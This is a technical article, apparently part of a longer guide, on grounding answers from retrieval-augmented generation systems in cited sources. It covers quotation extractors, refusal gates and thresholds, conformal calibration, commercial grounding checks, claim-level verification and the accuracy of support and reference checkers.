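The best extractor missed more than half of the words the annotators had selected, and about a third of what it returned was text they had not selected. The exact figures are uncertain because the test has only 20 queries and the annotators were the researchers themselves, who could not measure how well they agreed. They describe the task as partly subjective. For one query, they cut a chunk of 4,700 characters to a single sentence of 92 characters, but they kept 76% of another chunk.

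An extractor can refuse by marking nothing. The trained model returned nothing for 60 of the 100 chunks, so it must have missed at least 7 relevant ones. Mistral Small with the paragraph prompt returned nothing for 35, so it must have extracted text from at least 18 irrelevant ones. One query was about the number of downsampled training examples in work on detecting hate speech. A retrieved chunk described a hate-speech data set in detail but did not mention downsampling, and four of the extractors still returned passages from it. A help desk with such an extractor could answer the question about home internet with an exact passage about travel expenses.

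### Exact but misleading

Suppose an employee asks how many days a week staff may work remotely, and the system quotes "Employees may work remotely up to three days per week." The quotation is exact, the pointer is valid and the passage is relevant. But the quotation omits line 2, which allows more days with a manager's approval, so an employee who needs a fourth day may conclude that it is not allowed.

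None of the designs prevents this. A constrained model can close the bracket after line 1, and an extractor can mark line 1 but not line 2. Copying whole passages works better if the handbook's three lines form one passage, because the approval clause then always comes with the rule. But the memo forbids the fourth day, so the handbook alone would still mislead the employee. The system would have to retrieve the memo and show it too.

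People who see only the quotation are unlikely to notice the omission. GopherCite's raters saw the claim and the quotation, and the model that scored its answers also received the quotation rather than the full document. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that the method allows cherry-picked evidence. They suggest a second model that searches for quotations that count against the claim, which here might find line 2 or the memo.

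*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) provides some evidence on how often quotations mislead. GPT-4 wrote answers made up mostly of quotations, and human annotators checked whether the sources supported them. Only 3 of 1,383 citations failed, all because the quotation was out of context. One answer, to a question about what kind of right the right to property is in India, quoted "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right", which the source presented as one of the statements to be judged in a multiple-choice question.

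This low rate probably leaves out many misleading quotations like the one from the handbook. A citation passed if the source supported at least one claim in the sentence, and the handbook does support the claim that employees may work remotely up to three days a week. To catch the problem, an annotator would have to check what the quotation omits, which the test did not require.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, address citations that are unclear out of context. In their example, a passage introduces the Great Barrier Reef and later states that "the reef" became a World Heritage Site in 1981. The later sentence contains the answer but doesn't identify the reef. Their annotation rules require adding the nearest earlier clause that names the subject and cutting irrelevant words from the end of the sentence.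 In half of their 800 annotated examples, the citation needed more than one piece of text. They chose examples to include such cases, so the share in ordinary use may be lower. For policies and contracts, a developer could extend the rule to include any condition or exception that applies to the quoted sentence.

### What quotation alone leaves out

Sometimes the answer a user needs doesn't appear in any document. An employee who has worked remotely for two days this week might ask how many more days are allowed without approval. The answer is one, but a quotation-only system can show only the handbook's phrase "up to three days", so the employee has to do the subtraction. If the employee asks whether the handbook and the memo agree about a fourth day, the system can show both texts but cannot write "no".

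Some claims can't be supported by a short quotation, even in principle. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would require listing every president's occupation. Similarly, no short quotation can show that the documents don't cover home internet. A quotation-only system therefore needs a fixed refusal message written by the developer.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* compared several versions of answers to 480 questions to measure what users gain and lose. One version kept mostly to quotations. Another, which the study calls "entailed", could also reword the quotations, shorten them and draw conclusions that follow from them. When annotators gave a quoted answer less than the top rating for usefulness, the entailed version got the top rating 89.6% of the time. The quoted answers averaged 57 words and the entailed ones 33.

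Excessive length was the most common fault of the less useful quoted answers in three of the four question sets. On medical questions, 80% of the less useful answers were too long, including one that gave nine quotations in response to a question about how often to check blood sugar. Other faults depended more on the type of question. For questions that required combining facts, 52.5% of the less useful answers gave the premises without the conclusion. For example, one answer described two films and their directors but didn't say that the directors were from different countries, which was the answer to the question. When questions asked for an explanation suitable for a third-grader, 71.8% of the less useful answers had an unsuitable style, with words such as "bicameral" and "synodical".

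In return, quotations are quicker to check. Annotators needed over 40% more time to verify a sentence when the quotations were merely paraphrased, and up to three times as long for some of the freer versions. The sources also supported a larger share of the sentences in quoted answers. Models newer than GPT-4 may write better conclusions, but a reader still has to work out whether a paraphrase means the same as its source.

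The study recommends quotation for work such as legal research, where experts draw their own conclusions and need the exact text. It recommends paraphrase or entailed answers for tasks such as explaining medical records to patients, although none of its versions was both highly useful and easy to verify. A help desk could write a one-sentence conclusion, such as "You have one remote day left this week", above a copied passage that includes the approval clause. The guarantee would cover only the passage, so the interface should clearly distinguish it from the conclusion.

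## Can a separate component decide when to refuse?

A developer who doesn't want to leave refusal to the model can add a gate that blocks the whole answer. The gate computes a score for each question and sends a fixed refusal message if the score is below a threshold. It can compute the score before generation from the question and the retrieved passages, or after generation, when it can also use the model's draft.

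### On topic without the answer

The gate that needs the least computation reuses the retrieval score, which the search tool gives each passage for how closely it matches the question. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) contrast a web cache, which reports a miss when a page is absent, with semantic search, which always returns its best few passages, however poor they are. Code can apply a minimum score and refuse, without calling the model, when no passage reaches it.

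A threshold on the search score works when nothing in the collection resembles the question, but the home-internet question is harder. Suppose the travel policy says "The company pays for internet access in hotels." That sentence doesn't answer "Does the company pay for my home internet?", but it shares most of its words with the question, so the search might score it at 0.82. Another employee asks "How often can I stay at home?" Line 1 of the handbook answers this in different words ("Employees may work remotely up to three days per week"), so it might score only 0.74. Any threshold high enough to block the first question would also block the second.

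LlamaIndex's *rag failure mode checklist*, a troubleshooting guide for developers of retrieval systems, lists high similarity scores on irrelevant passages as a symptom of this problem. It recommends discarding low-scoring passages and adding a reranker, a second model that rescores the retrieved passages. Both remove passages on the wrong topic, but they may not remove the hotel sentence.

Chen and colleagues tested how well word overlap separates answerable from unanswerable questions on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages. They counted how many of a question's words appear in the passage. Ranking by this count placed answerable questions above unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but above unanswerable questions that annotators had written about the same passage only 57.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A relevance scorer built on a small language model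 raised the second figure to 69.9%.

### The share attempted and the error rate

Every threshold trades unsupported answers against needless refusals. The standard framework for this trade is selective prediction, which Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, traces to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017). It uses two numbers:

- share attempted = questions answered / all questions
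- selective error rate = wrong answers / questions answered

Researchers usually call the first number "coverage", which has nothing to do with the share of claims that have a citation.

Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions and the documents don't contain answers to 200 of them. A gate catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly stops 5% of the other 800, so it lets 20 unanswerable questions through to the model and refuses 40 answerable ones. Assume for simplicity that the model invents an answer to every unanswerable question it receives and answers the rest correctly. The system then attempts 780 questions and gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 20% without the gate.

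The developer can loosen or tighten the threshold. The first and last rows below use invented rates for the same gate:

| Threshold | Unanswerable questions caught | Answerable questions stopped | Unsupported answers | False refusals | Share attempted | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70% | 1% | 60 | 8 | 85.2% | 7.0% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 20 | 40 | 78.0% | 2.6% |
| Strict | 97% | 20% | 6 | 160 | 64.6% | 0.9% |

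Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one prevents 14 unsupported answers and adds 120 false refusals. This is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer is more than about 8.5 times as harmful as a false refusal. A bank might accept that trade-off for questions about mortgage penalties, but a help desk that refuses a fifth of the questions it could answer will probably lose its users.

### Judging whether the passages suffice

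Unlike a retrieval score, a sufficiency classifier tests whether the passages contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that later work builds on. A question Q and a context C have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ to Q is plausible given the information in C. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, so a system can apply it while it runs.

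"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. A′ does not have to be true, so an outdated handbook can be sufficient context for a wrong answer. Contradictory information counts as insufficient, so a gate built on this definition would refuse the question about a fourth remote day instead of letting the model report the disagreement.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts, many of which mentioned the right names without containing the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with the definition and one worked example, agreed with the labels 93.0% of the time. FLAMe, a cheaper model with 24 billion parameters, agreed 87.8% of the time. The precision and recall they report imply these counts:

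| Classifier | Insufficient contexts caught (of 53) | Sufficient contexts wrongly rejected (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example | 49 | 4 |
| FLAMe | 43 | 4 |

Gemini's rates, about 92% and 6%, are close to those of the middle threshold above. The test is small, so the measured accuracy of 93% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 87% to 96%.

They then used Gemini to sort the questions in three larger sets by whether the passages were sufficient to answer them, and tested models on these sets. Models abstained less often when given retrieved passages, even though many of the passages were insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without passages to 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%.

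Models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose context was labelled insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model filled a gap from memory, or the classifier had mislabelled the context. Joren and colleagues conclude that refusing whenever the context is insufficient would lose too many correct answers. Their argument is good for ordinary question answering but weaker under a "cite or refuse" rule, because an answer from memory has no passage to cite and the employee can't check it. The classifier's mistakes are a problem under either rule.

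Their alternative combines the sufficiency label with the language model's estimate of its own correctness. A simple statistical model (a logistic regression) uses both to predict whether the answer is wrong, and the developer sets a threshold on that prediction. Compared with using the language model's estimate alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10 percentage points in the better cases. It added nothing for Gemma 27B on the hardest question set, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time. All of these models date from 2024.

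### A smaller and newer classifier

A frontier model is an expensive gate to run on every question. Chen and colleagues built RINSE, a scorer that takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, from three smaller components:

- The first splits the question into overlapping fragments and looks for a passage that matches each one. The fragment "home internet" would have only a partial match in the sentence about hotels.
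- The second is a model trained to extract answers, which measures whether any piece of text looks more like an answer than "no answer" does.
- The third has a language model of 1.5 billion parameters read the question and the top five passages together, and measures how closely its internal state resembles the states that sufficient evidence produced in training.

Larger sets of passages tend to raise these scores even when none of the passages contains an answer, so RINSE corrects each score for the number of passages before adding the three with equal weight.

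Chen and colleagues tested RINSE on pairs of contexts from the same example, one sufficient and one insufficient. RINSE scored the sufficient context higher in 83.7% of pairs, averaged over six data sets. The corresponding figure for GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI model given Joren and colleagues' prompt, was 78.4%. The comparison puts Luna at a slight disadvantage because it could answer only yes or no. It gave both contexts the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the data set, and each tie counted as half a success.

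The home-internet question most resembles the SQuAD 2.0 pairs, in which the passage is on topic but doesn't answer the question. RINSE had its lowest score on this data set, 68.4%, while Luna scored 79.9%.

The results were much weaker when RINSE worked as an actual gate. Chen and colleagues put it in front of 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all already instructed to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. On average, the gate reduced the share of questions the models answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. For the 1,000 questions above, that would mean about 25 fewer unsupported answers and about 60 more false refusals.

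The pairwise test is easier than a gate's task because it only requires the right order within a pair from one example, while a gate has to apply a single threshold to every question. If questions about leave generally score higher than questions about expenses, one threshold will suit neither group. A developer should therefore ask for a classifier's error rates at a fixed threshold, because ranking accuracy can be high even when the gate performs poorly.

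### Scoring the draft

Joren and colleagues found that models often misread passages that contain enough information to answer the question. A gate can catch this error only if it runs after generation, which means the model writes some answers that nobody will see. GopherCite's scoring model was a gate of this kind. Hintsanen's support-deficit gate combines measures of how much repeated answers agree, how stable they are when the question is reworded, and how much they overlap with the supplied text.

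Scores based on confidence can fail because a model can be confident without evidence. Chen and colleagues tested four methods that read a generated answer on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model can have memorised. All four ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 50% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. One of them compared the answer with the passages, so the problem isn't limited to confidence scores. However, all four used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

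### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Conformal methods choose the threshold from labelled examples and attach a guarantee to it. Because a score is an imperfect proxy for whether an answer is wrong, these methods compare scores with true errors on a held-out calibration set, as *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) explains. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses one such method, conformal risk control, for systems that either answer or abstain.

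For calibration question i and threshold λ, the loss Lᵢ(λ) is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. Under a "cite or refuse" rule, an answer that the passages don't support would count as wrong. The developer picks a target error rate α and takes the loosest threshold at which

(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + ... + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If λ̂ is that threshold, the guarantee for the next question is

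E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α

which means that the system answers it wrongly with probability at most α.

If the 1,000 questions above are the calibration set and the target is 2.5%, the loose threshold gives 61/1,001, or 6.1%, which is too high. The middle threshold gives 21/1,001, or 2.1%, so the rule selects it over the strict one.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next question as an error, because its outcome is not yet known. The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration questions and the next question were equally likely to arrive in any order. Under that assumption, the next question is no more likely to be an error than any other of the n + 1, and the rule keeps the error rate over all of them at or below α even if the next answer is wrong. The argument also requires that a stricter threshold never add errors, which holds here because tightening the threshold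 only turns answers into refusals.

The extra 1 also sets a minimum sample size. With fewer than 39 labelled questions, 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds 2.5%, so the system can meet the target only by refusing everything. *Pause and Reflect* points out that always abstaining satisfies the bound trivially, so the guarantee doesn't make a system useful.

The target here is a share of all questions. At the middle threshold, the system gives wrong answers to 2.0% of all questions, but 2.6% of the answers employees receive are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) presents a method with guarantees about both the answers given and how often the system answers. The method's answers were correct 75.0% of the time on average across six data sets, the best result among the methods compared.

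### Where the conformal guarantee stops

The guarantee holds on average, not for any particular answer or kind of question. If one question in ten concerns expenses, a system could answer 25% of those wrongly, make no other mistakes, and still meet an overall error target of 2.5%.

It also fails when the questions change. Suppose the company announces a new scheme for working from home before anyone has updated the handbook, and half of all questions now have no answer in the documents. The gate still catches 90% of the unanswerable questions and stops 5% of the answerable ones, but it lets through 50 unsupported answers per 1,000 questions. That is 5% of all questions, twice the target, and 9.5% of the answers given. The formula's guarantee doesn't cover the new questions because they are not exchangeable with the old ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in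 LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on held-out questions, but explicitly claims no conformal guarantee for cases such as a shift in the questions.

New documents, a different search tool or a new model can also break the assumption. After any such change, the developer has to label a new sample and set the threshold again.

The labels must also be correct. One shortcut is to label a context unanswerable whenever the search missed the passage marked as the source in the benchmark. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested this shortcut in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, using a set of conversational questions and four search tools. Between 28% and 72% of the contexts without a marked passage still contained the answer, often in a neighbouring part of the same page, and the share rose as the search tools improved. The small model Qwen3-4B answered 62% to 67% of these supposedly unanswerable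 cases correctly, compared with 1% when it had no documents. A developer who calibrates on such labels will count supported answers as errors and set the gate too strictly.

### Commercial thresholds

Cloud providers sell gates that score the finished draft. The AWS Bedrock manual page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two scores. The grounding score measures whether the source supports the answer, and the relevance score measures whether the answer addresses the question. For the home-internet question, "Yes, the company pays" should get a low grounding score. "You may work remotely up to three days a week" should get a high grounding score but a low relevance score.

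The developer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score. A threshold of 1 would block everything, so the service rejects it. AWS's *API GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists two actions for an answer that fails. BLOCK replaces the answer with the developer's message, and NONE only reports the failure. AWS says on its news blog that a customer-facing financial application, for example, may need a high threshold.

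Developers can't tell from the manual or the threshold how many errors to expect. AWS offers 0.7 as a reasonable starting point for conversational uses of its Standard tier, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the answers with that score are sound. The older Classic tier lowers the score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing as well as for invented facts, and the same answer can score differently in each tier. AWS therefore advises developers to retest their thresholds when they switch tiers. An update that leaves out the tier setting resets the gate to Classic, so developers can also switch by accident.

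Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that returns a support score from 0 to 1 and leaves the application to act on it. The score is roughly the fraction of claims that the sources support, with each sentence counted as one claim. In Google's example, the first sentence of the answer correctly says that James Cameron directed *Titanic*. The second says that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet, which is half true, and it gets no citation. The answer scores 0.54.

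A long answer can get a high score of this kind even if one of its sentences is unsupported. If nine sentences have support and the tenth is invented, the score should be around 0.9, so the answer would pass a threshold of 0.7. Google's adjustable threshold, 0.6 by default, instead sets how strong the evidence must be before a sentence gets a citation, and doesn't block the answer.

### What blocking can guarantee

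Code can guarantee that a blocked draft never reaches the employee, but only if it holds back the whole answer until the score arrives. AWS warns that when an application streams the answer as the model writes it, the user may read an irrelevant response before the service flags it. The developer also has to decide what happens when the scoring service fails or the answer exceeds the service's limit of 5,000 characters. Sending the refusal message in those cases preserves the guarantee.

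The score can still be wrong, and the refusal message should allow for this. At the middle threshold, the gate refused 220 questions, 40 of which the documents answered. Telling those 40 employees "The documents don't cover this" would be false. "I couldn't produce an answer supported by the documents" would be true for all 220 questions. On Bedrock, the developer writes one message for all blocked answers, so it also has to suit answers blocked for irrelevance or for breaking some other content rule.

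A gate that can only pass or block a whole answer works badly when the evidence covers only part of the question. An employee might ask, "How many days may I work remotely, and does the company pay for my internet?" when the handbook allows three remote days but doesn't mention internet costs. If the draft answers the first part correctly and invents an answer to the second, the gate must either pass the invented answer or block the correct one with it. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such questions, where the system should answer one part and abstain on the other.

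## Can a system check each claim before the user sees it?

A system can test each claim in a draft and show only the claims that pass. When the employee asks about both remote days and home internet, the system could keep the three-day rule and remove the invented allowance, whereas a gate on the whole answer would have to pass or block both. The result depends on the test's accuracy, and current models often misjudge whether a passage supports a sentence.

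### From answer to claims

Suppose the help desk's model drafts this answer: "You may work remotely up to three days a week, and your manager can approve more (lines 1 and 2). The company also pays for your home internet (line 3)." The system then takes four steps:

1. It splits the draft into three claims, about the three days, the manager's approval and the internet.
2. It finds the citation for each claim and fetches the cited text.
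3. It tests each claim against that text. The internet claim fails, because line 3 only allows exceptions for approved accommodations.
4. It deletes the failed claim, tries to repair it, or declines that part of the question. If no claim survives, it sends the refusal message.

The claim about the manager's approval still passes, because step 3 doesn't read the finance memo.

A claim has to make sense by itself before a system can test it. *CREDENCE* (2026) splits an example sentence about Albert Einstein into a claim about special relativity and "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." Nobody can check the second claim without knowing who "he" is, so a repair step puts the name back. Splitting must also preserve words that change the meaning, such as "not", "may" and "up to". *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) instructs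 its splitting model to keep these words, and doesn't show that model the documents, so they can't influence its wording of the claims.

Splitting an answer into separate claims works fairly well. A manual check of 120 segments for *VetScore* (2026), which tests answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11, most of them minor. Five of the 11 slightly changed the meaning. Checking whether a source supports each claim is the weak step. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking scientific manuscripts, matched citations to the right entry in the reference list every time, but its four-way verdict on support was right only 71% of the time. Its final version used gpt-5.6-terra, a recent OpenAI model.

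### Exact tests and judgements about support

A mechanical test compares strings, while an entailment model, like the one in citeformer's optional check, judges whether the claim follows from the passage. The two methods fail on different claims, as these examples citing line 1 of the handbook show:

| Claim | Does each number appear in line 1? | Does line 1 support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| You may work remotely up to three days a week | Yes | Yes |
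| You may work remotely up to five days a week | No | No |
| You must work remotely at least three days a week | Yes | No |
| You may work remotely up to 3 days a week | No, the line spells out "three" | Yes |

A string test wrongly passes the third claim and wrongly rejects the fourth. An entailment model could get all four right, but it might also get any of them wrong. The string test gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute.

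### VERITYGATE's four gates

*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a credit card recommendation system that takes mechanical testing about as far as it can go. A conventional optimiser calculates the best one to three cards for a customer's spending, and a language model explains the choice. The optimiser outputs numbered records, each with a type, such as the best card in a spending category or the point at which a card's rewards cover its annual fee.

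The model has to return a list of claims. Each contains a sentence for the customer, a claim type, and separate fields in which the model declares the records, names and numbers it relied on. Code then puts each claim through four gates. Gupta illustrates them with two claims, simplified from ones the models wrote:

- The card us-bank-altitude-go earns the customer $1031.00 and has no fee (a claim that justifies a fee)
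- "citi-strata-elite wins DINING (delta $691.60 over amex-gold)" (a comparison)

| Gate | Test | Fee claim | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence exists | Each cited record is in the optimiser's output | ev_5 passes | ev_7 passes |
| 2. Names | Each declared card, category or currency is on the allowed list | us-bank-altitude-go passes | amex-gold fails |
| 3. Numbers | Each declared number exactly matches an allowed string | 1031.00 passes | 691.60 passes |
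| 4. Evidence type | The claim cites the type of record that its claim type requires | A fee record, so it passes | A category-winner record, so it passes |

The fee claim goes to the customer. The comparison goes back to the model with the message "citedEntity not allowed: amex-gold", and the model gets one attempt to repair it. Code checks the new list of claims, and the customer sees only those that pass every check.

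None of the gates checks whether the records support a claim. The allowed numbers come from all of the optimiser's records combined, so a claim that gives one card's fee to another can pass as long as the fee and the second card's name are both on the lists.

Gupta tested 50 invented spending profiles with three goals each, using three models and two prompts, which makes 900 explanations without repair and another 900 with one repair. One prompt supplied all the evidence and the allowed strings, while the other gave only a short summary. These are the results with the full evidence:

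| Model | Claims rejected before repair | Claims rejected after one repair | Verified claims per explanation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 72.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.9% | 58.7% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9% | 45.7% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

These are rejection rates, so they don't mean that 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims were false. A claim can be true and still fail because it cites the wrong type of record or writes a number in the wrong format.

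### Real records of the wrong type

Invented records were rare. Across 150 explanations before repair, GPT-4o-mini made 6 such errors and Sonnet made 1. The prompt listed every permitted identifier, so the model only had to copy one.

Models had much more trouble matching claims to the right types of evidence. After one repair, 97.0% of GPT-4o-mini's failing claims, 98.7% of Llama's and all 841 of Sonnet's had the wrong evidence types. In a smaller rerun that saved the full citations, 138 of the 139 claims that failed Gate 4 did include a citation. For example, of the 40 failed claims justifying a fee, 25 cited a category-winner record.

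The original prompt showed each record's type but not which type each kind of claim had to cite. Much of the rejection rate therefore reflects a convention that was missing from the prompt. The convention is mostly reasonable, since at least two of three human raters agreed with Gate 4's decision on 22 of 25 rejected claims. One rater was more lenient and accepted a record of final totals as evidence for a comparison.

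The repair message states the missing rule, but most of the type errors remained after it. A second repair, which Gupta tried only with Sonnet, raised the share of claims that passed by 0.77 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.22 to 2.81. By then almost every name, number and identifier was correct, so the second message could only repeat the kind of feedback that had just failed. Gupta suggests constrained decoding as the next step. A grammar could restrict the model to fee records when it writes a claim about a fee, which would guarantee the right type of record but not the correct record.

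### 2400.0, 2400.00 and facts the model didn't declare

Gupta also asked three people to judge 25 claims, 10 that had passed and 15 that one of the first three gates had rejected. The raters checked whether every name and number in the sentence appeared in the evidence.

In four cases, all three raters accepted a claim that the code had rejected. The main cause was a mismatch in number formats. The model wrote 2400.0 and the record contained 2400.00, which an exact string comparison treats as different. A developer can fix this by converting both to numbers before comparing them.

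The opposite error, passing a bad claim, is more serious. One claim contained "general purchases", a phrase that wasn't on the allowed list, but the model had left the claim's declaration fields empty. The gates check only those fields, so they had nothing to test and the claim passed. All three raters rejected it. Two of the six claim types have no Gate 4 rule, and the software treats a missing field as an empty one. Under these rules, a claim of either type with no declarations will pass regardless of its wording.

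VERITYGATE's guarantee therefore covers only what the model declares, not the prose that the customer reads. Code could narrow this gap by extracting the numbers and known card names from that prose and rejecting any that the model hadn't declared. This check would still miss a false statement without a number or a card name, such as "this card is easy to get".

### A higher pass rate and a shorter answer

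Repair raised the pass rate of Sonnet's claims from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the customer got fewer verified claims. Judging by the averages, Sonnet wrote about 13.7 claims per explanation before repair and 12.3 after, because it dropped some claims instead of correcting them. With GPT-4o-mini, the prompt with less evidence had the higher pass rate before repair (26.1% compared with 19.7%) but still produced fewer verified claims, because the model made fewer specific statements that could fail.

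A system can reach a 100% pass rate by deleting every claim except the safest one, so developers need to report both the pass rate and the number of claims that reach the user. After one repair, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no verified claims left. A "cite or refuse" system should send its refusal message in those cases.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared deletion with two kinds of repair, replacement and rewriting, on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. One answer claimed, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gave the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details. Replacement substituted the source's wording, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

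| Action on a failed claim | Claims remaining | Answers judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete it | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text, or delete it | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it, or replace or delete it | 79.3% | 70.5% |

The last column gives the verdicts of Llama-3.1-70B. Two other models also ranked deletion best. But the percentages are unreliable, because Llama found unsupported content in 78.4% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. A claim can also count as "remaining" without being useful, as when one replacement turned a claim about a restaurant's ambiance into a sentence about its confusing menu.

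The support checker also caused a lot of unnecessary editing. It caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but the annotators had marked only 40.1% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers. At the help desk, if the checker wrongly flagged "your manager can approve more," the answer would give only the three-day limit, which is accurate but would mislead an employee who needs a fourth day.

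When a cited passage doesn't support a claim, the system in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for another supplied passage that does. If the checker approves the new passage, the system moves the citation there. Otherwise it keeps the sentence and marks it as unverified. On a test set where a supporting passage always existed, a simple word-matching search ranked the right one first 69% of the time. In real answers, most of the truly unsupported claims had no such passage. An "unverified" label suits a researcher who will check the source, but a strict "cite or refuse" rule would require the system to delete the sentence.

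### How accurate are the support checkers?

Goo and colleagues tested five checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled. The last two columns below convert their results to 1,000 claims, assuming that the passages support 900 of them:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Good claims lost (of 900) | Bad claims passed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
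| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task | 90% | 54% | 90 | 46 |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a literature-search system | 50% | 92% | 450 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 486 | 8 |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% | 630 | 4 |
| DeBERTa, a small entailment model | 25% | 97% | 675 | 3 |

Most of the variation between checkers comes from how strict each one is by default. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa rank supported claims above unsupported ones about equally well, so a developer could adjust their thresholds to give similar results.

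The choice of checker strongly affects the reported error rate. On the same set of generated answers, the most lenient checker flagged about 3% of citations as unsupported, while the strictest flagged up to 18%. Checkers also flagged different citations, with one accepting 60% to 80% of those that another flagged.

A threshold with a statistical guarantee has the weakness described in the last section. Goo and colleagues set one to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using examples where the cited passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. On harder examples, where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim, the threshold caught 37%. The question about home internet and the sentence about hotel internet are like these harder examples.

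Newer and larger models also reject many good citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 624 claims, each paired with a web source, after altering many of the claims to contain errors. One altered claim described the Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, as a finite sum, while the cited textbook describes it as infinite. The models rejected at least 86% of even the subtlest kinds of altered claim, but they rejected between 18.3% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47.0% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the claims that the source did support. Their F1 scores for accepting good claims ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, too close together to separate the models statistically, although the most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. All the claims came from one long, deliberately difficult report, so error rates on ordinary answers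 may differ.

A support check also can't detect citations that a model has added to an answer it wrote from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether four entailment models could distinguish these from citations to passages that the writing model had used. They averaged 0.532, where guessing scores 0.5, because the writing model picks a passage that agrees with what it wrote. For "cite or refuse" this is a minor problem, because the reader can still verify the claim.

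### Checking that a reference exists

It is harder to tell whether a reference exists when there is no list of supplied documents to check it against. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how well tools do this, using a benchmark of 2,526 references to research papers. Some are real, and the others each have one of 14 kinds of error, such as a fabricated DOI, swapped authors, or a title that differs from a real one by a word or two.

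The last two columns below show what the rates would mean for 1,000 references if 2% of them were fabricated, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions:

| Tool | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 4 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 10 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 18 | 158 |
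| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 17 | 403 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 18 | 688 |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 20 | 36 |

Sonnet catches nearly all the invented references, but about nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. Automatically deleting every reference it flags would therefore remove far more real references than invented ones. *CiteAudit* (2026), a similar benchmark, also found that most existing tools either miss invented references or reject real ones.

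Database access can increase false alarms. When Kim and colleagues let Sonnet call bibtex-updater, a program that searches several databases, Sonnet's false alarm rate rose to about 3.4 times its rate without tools. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing, but every database lacks some real papers. The combination in the last row works better because bibtex-updater settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to the model. Kim and colleagues built bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

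GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of real references from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1% on the main set, probably because it had seen few of those papers in training. The rankings depend on what counts as an invented reference. Kim and colleagues count real papers cited with the wrong venue as invented. If flags on real works with wrong details count as false alarms instead, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the combination.

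### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

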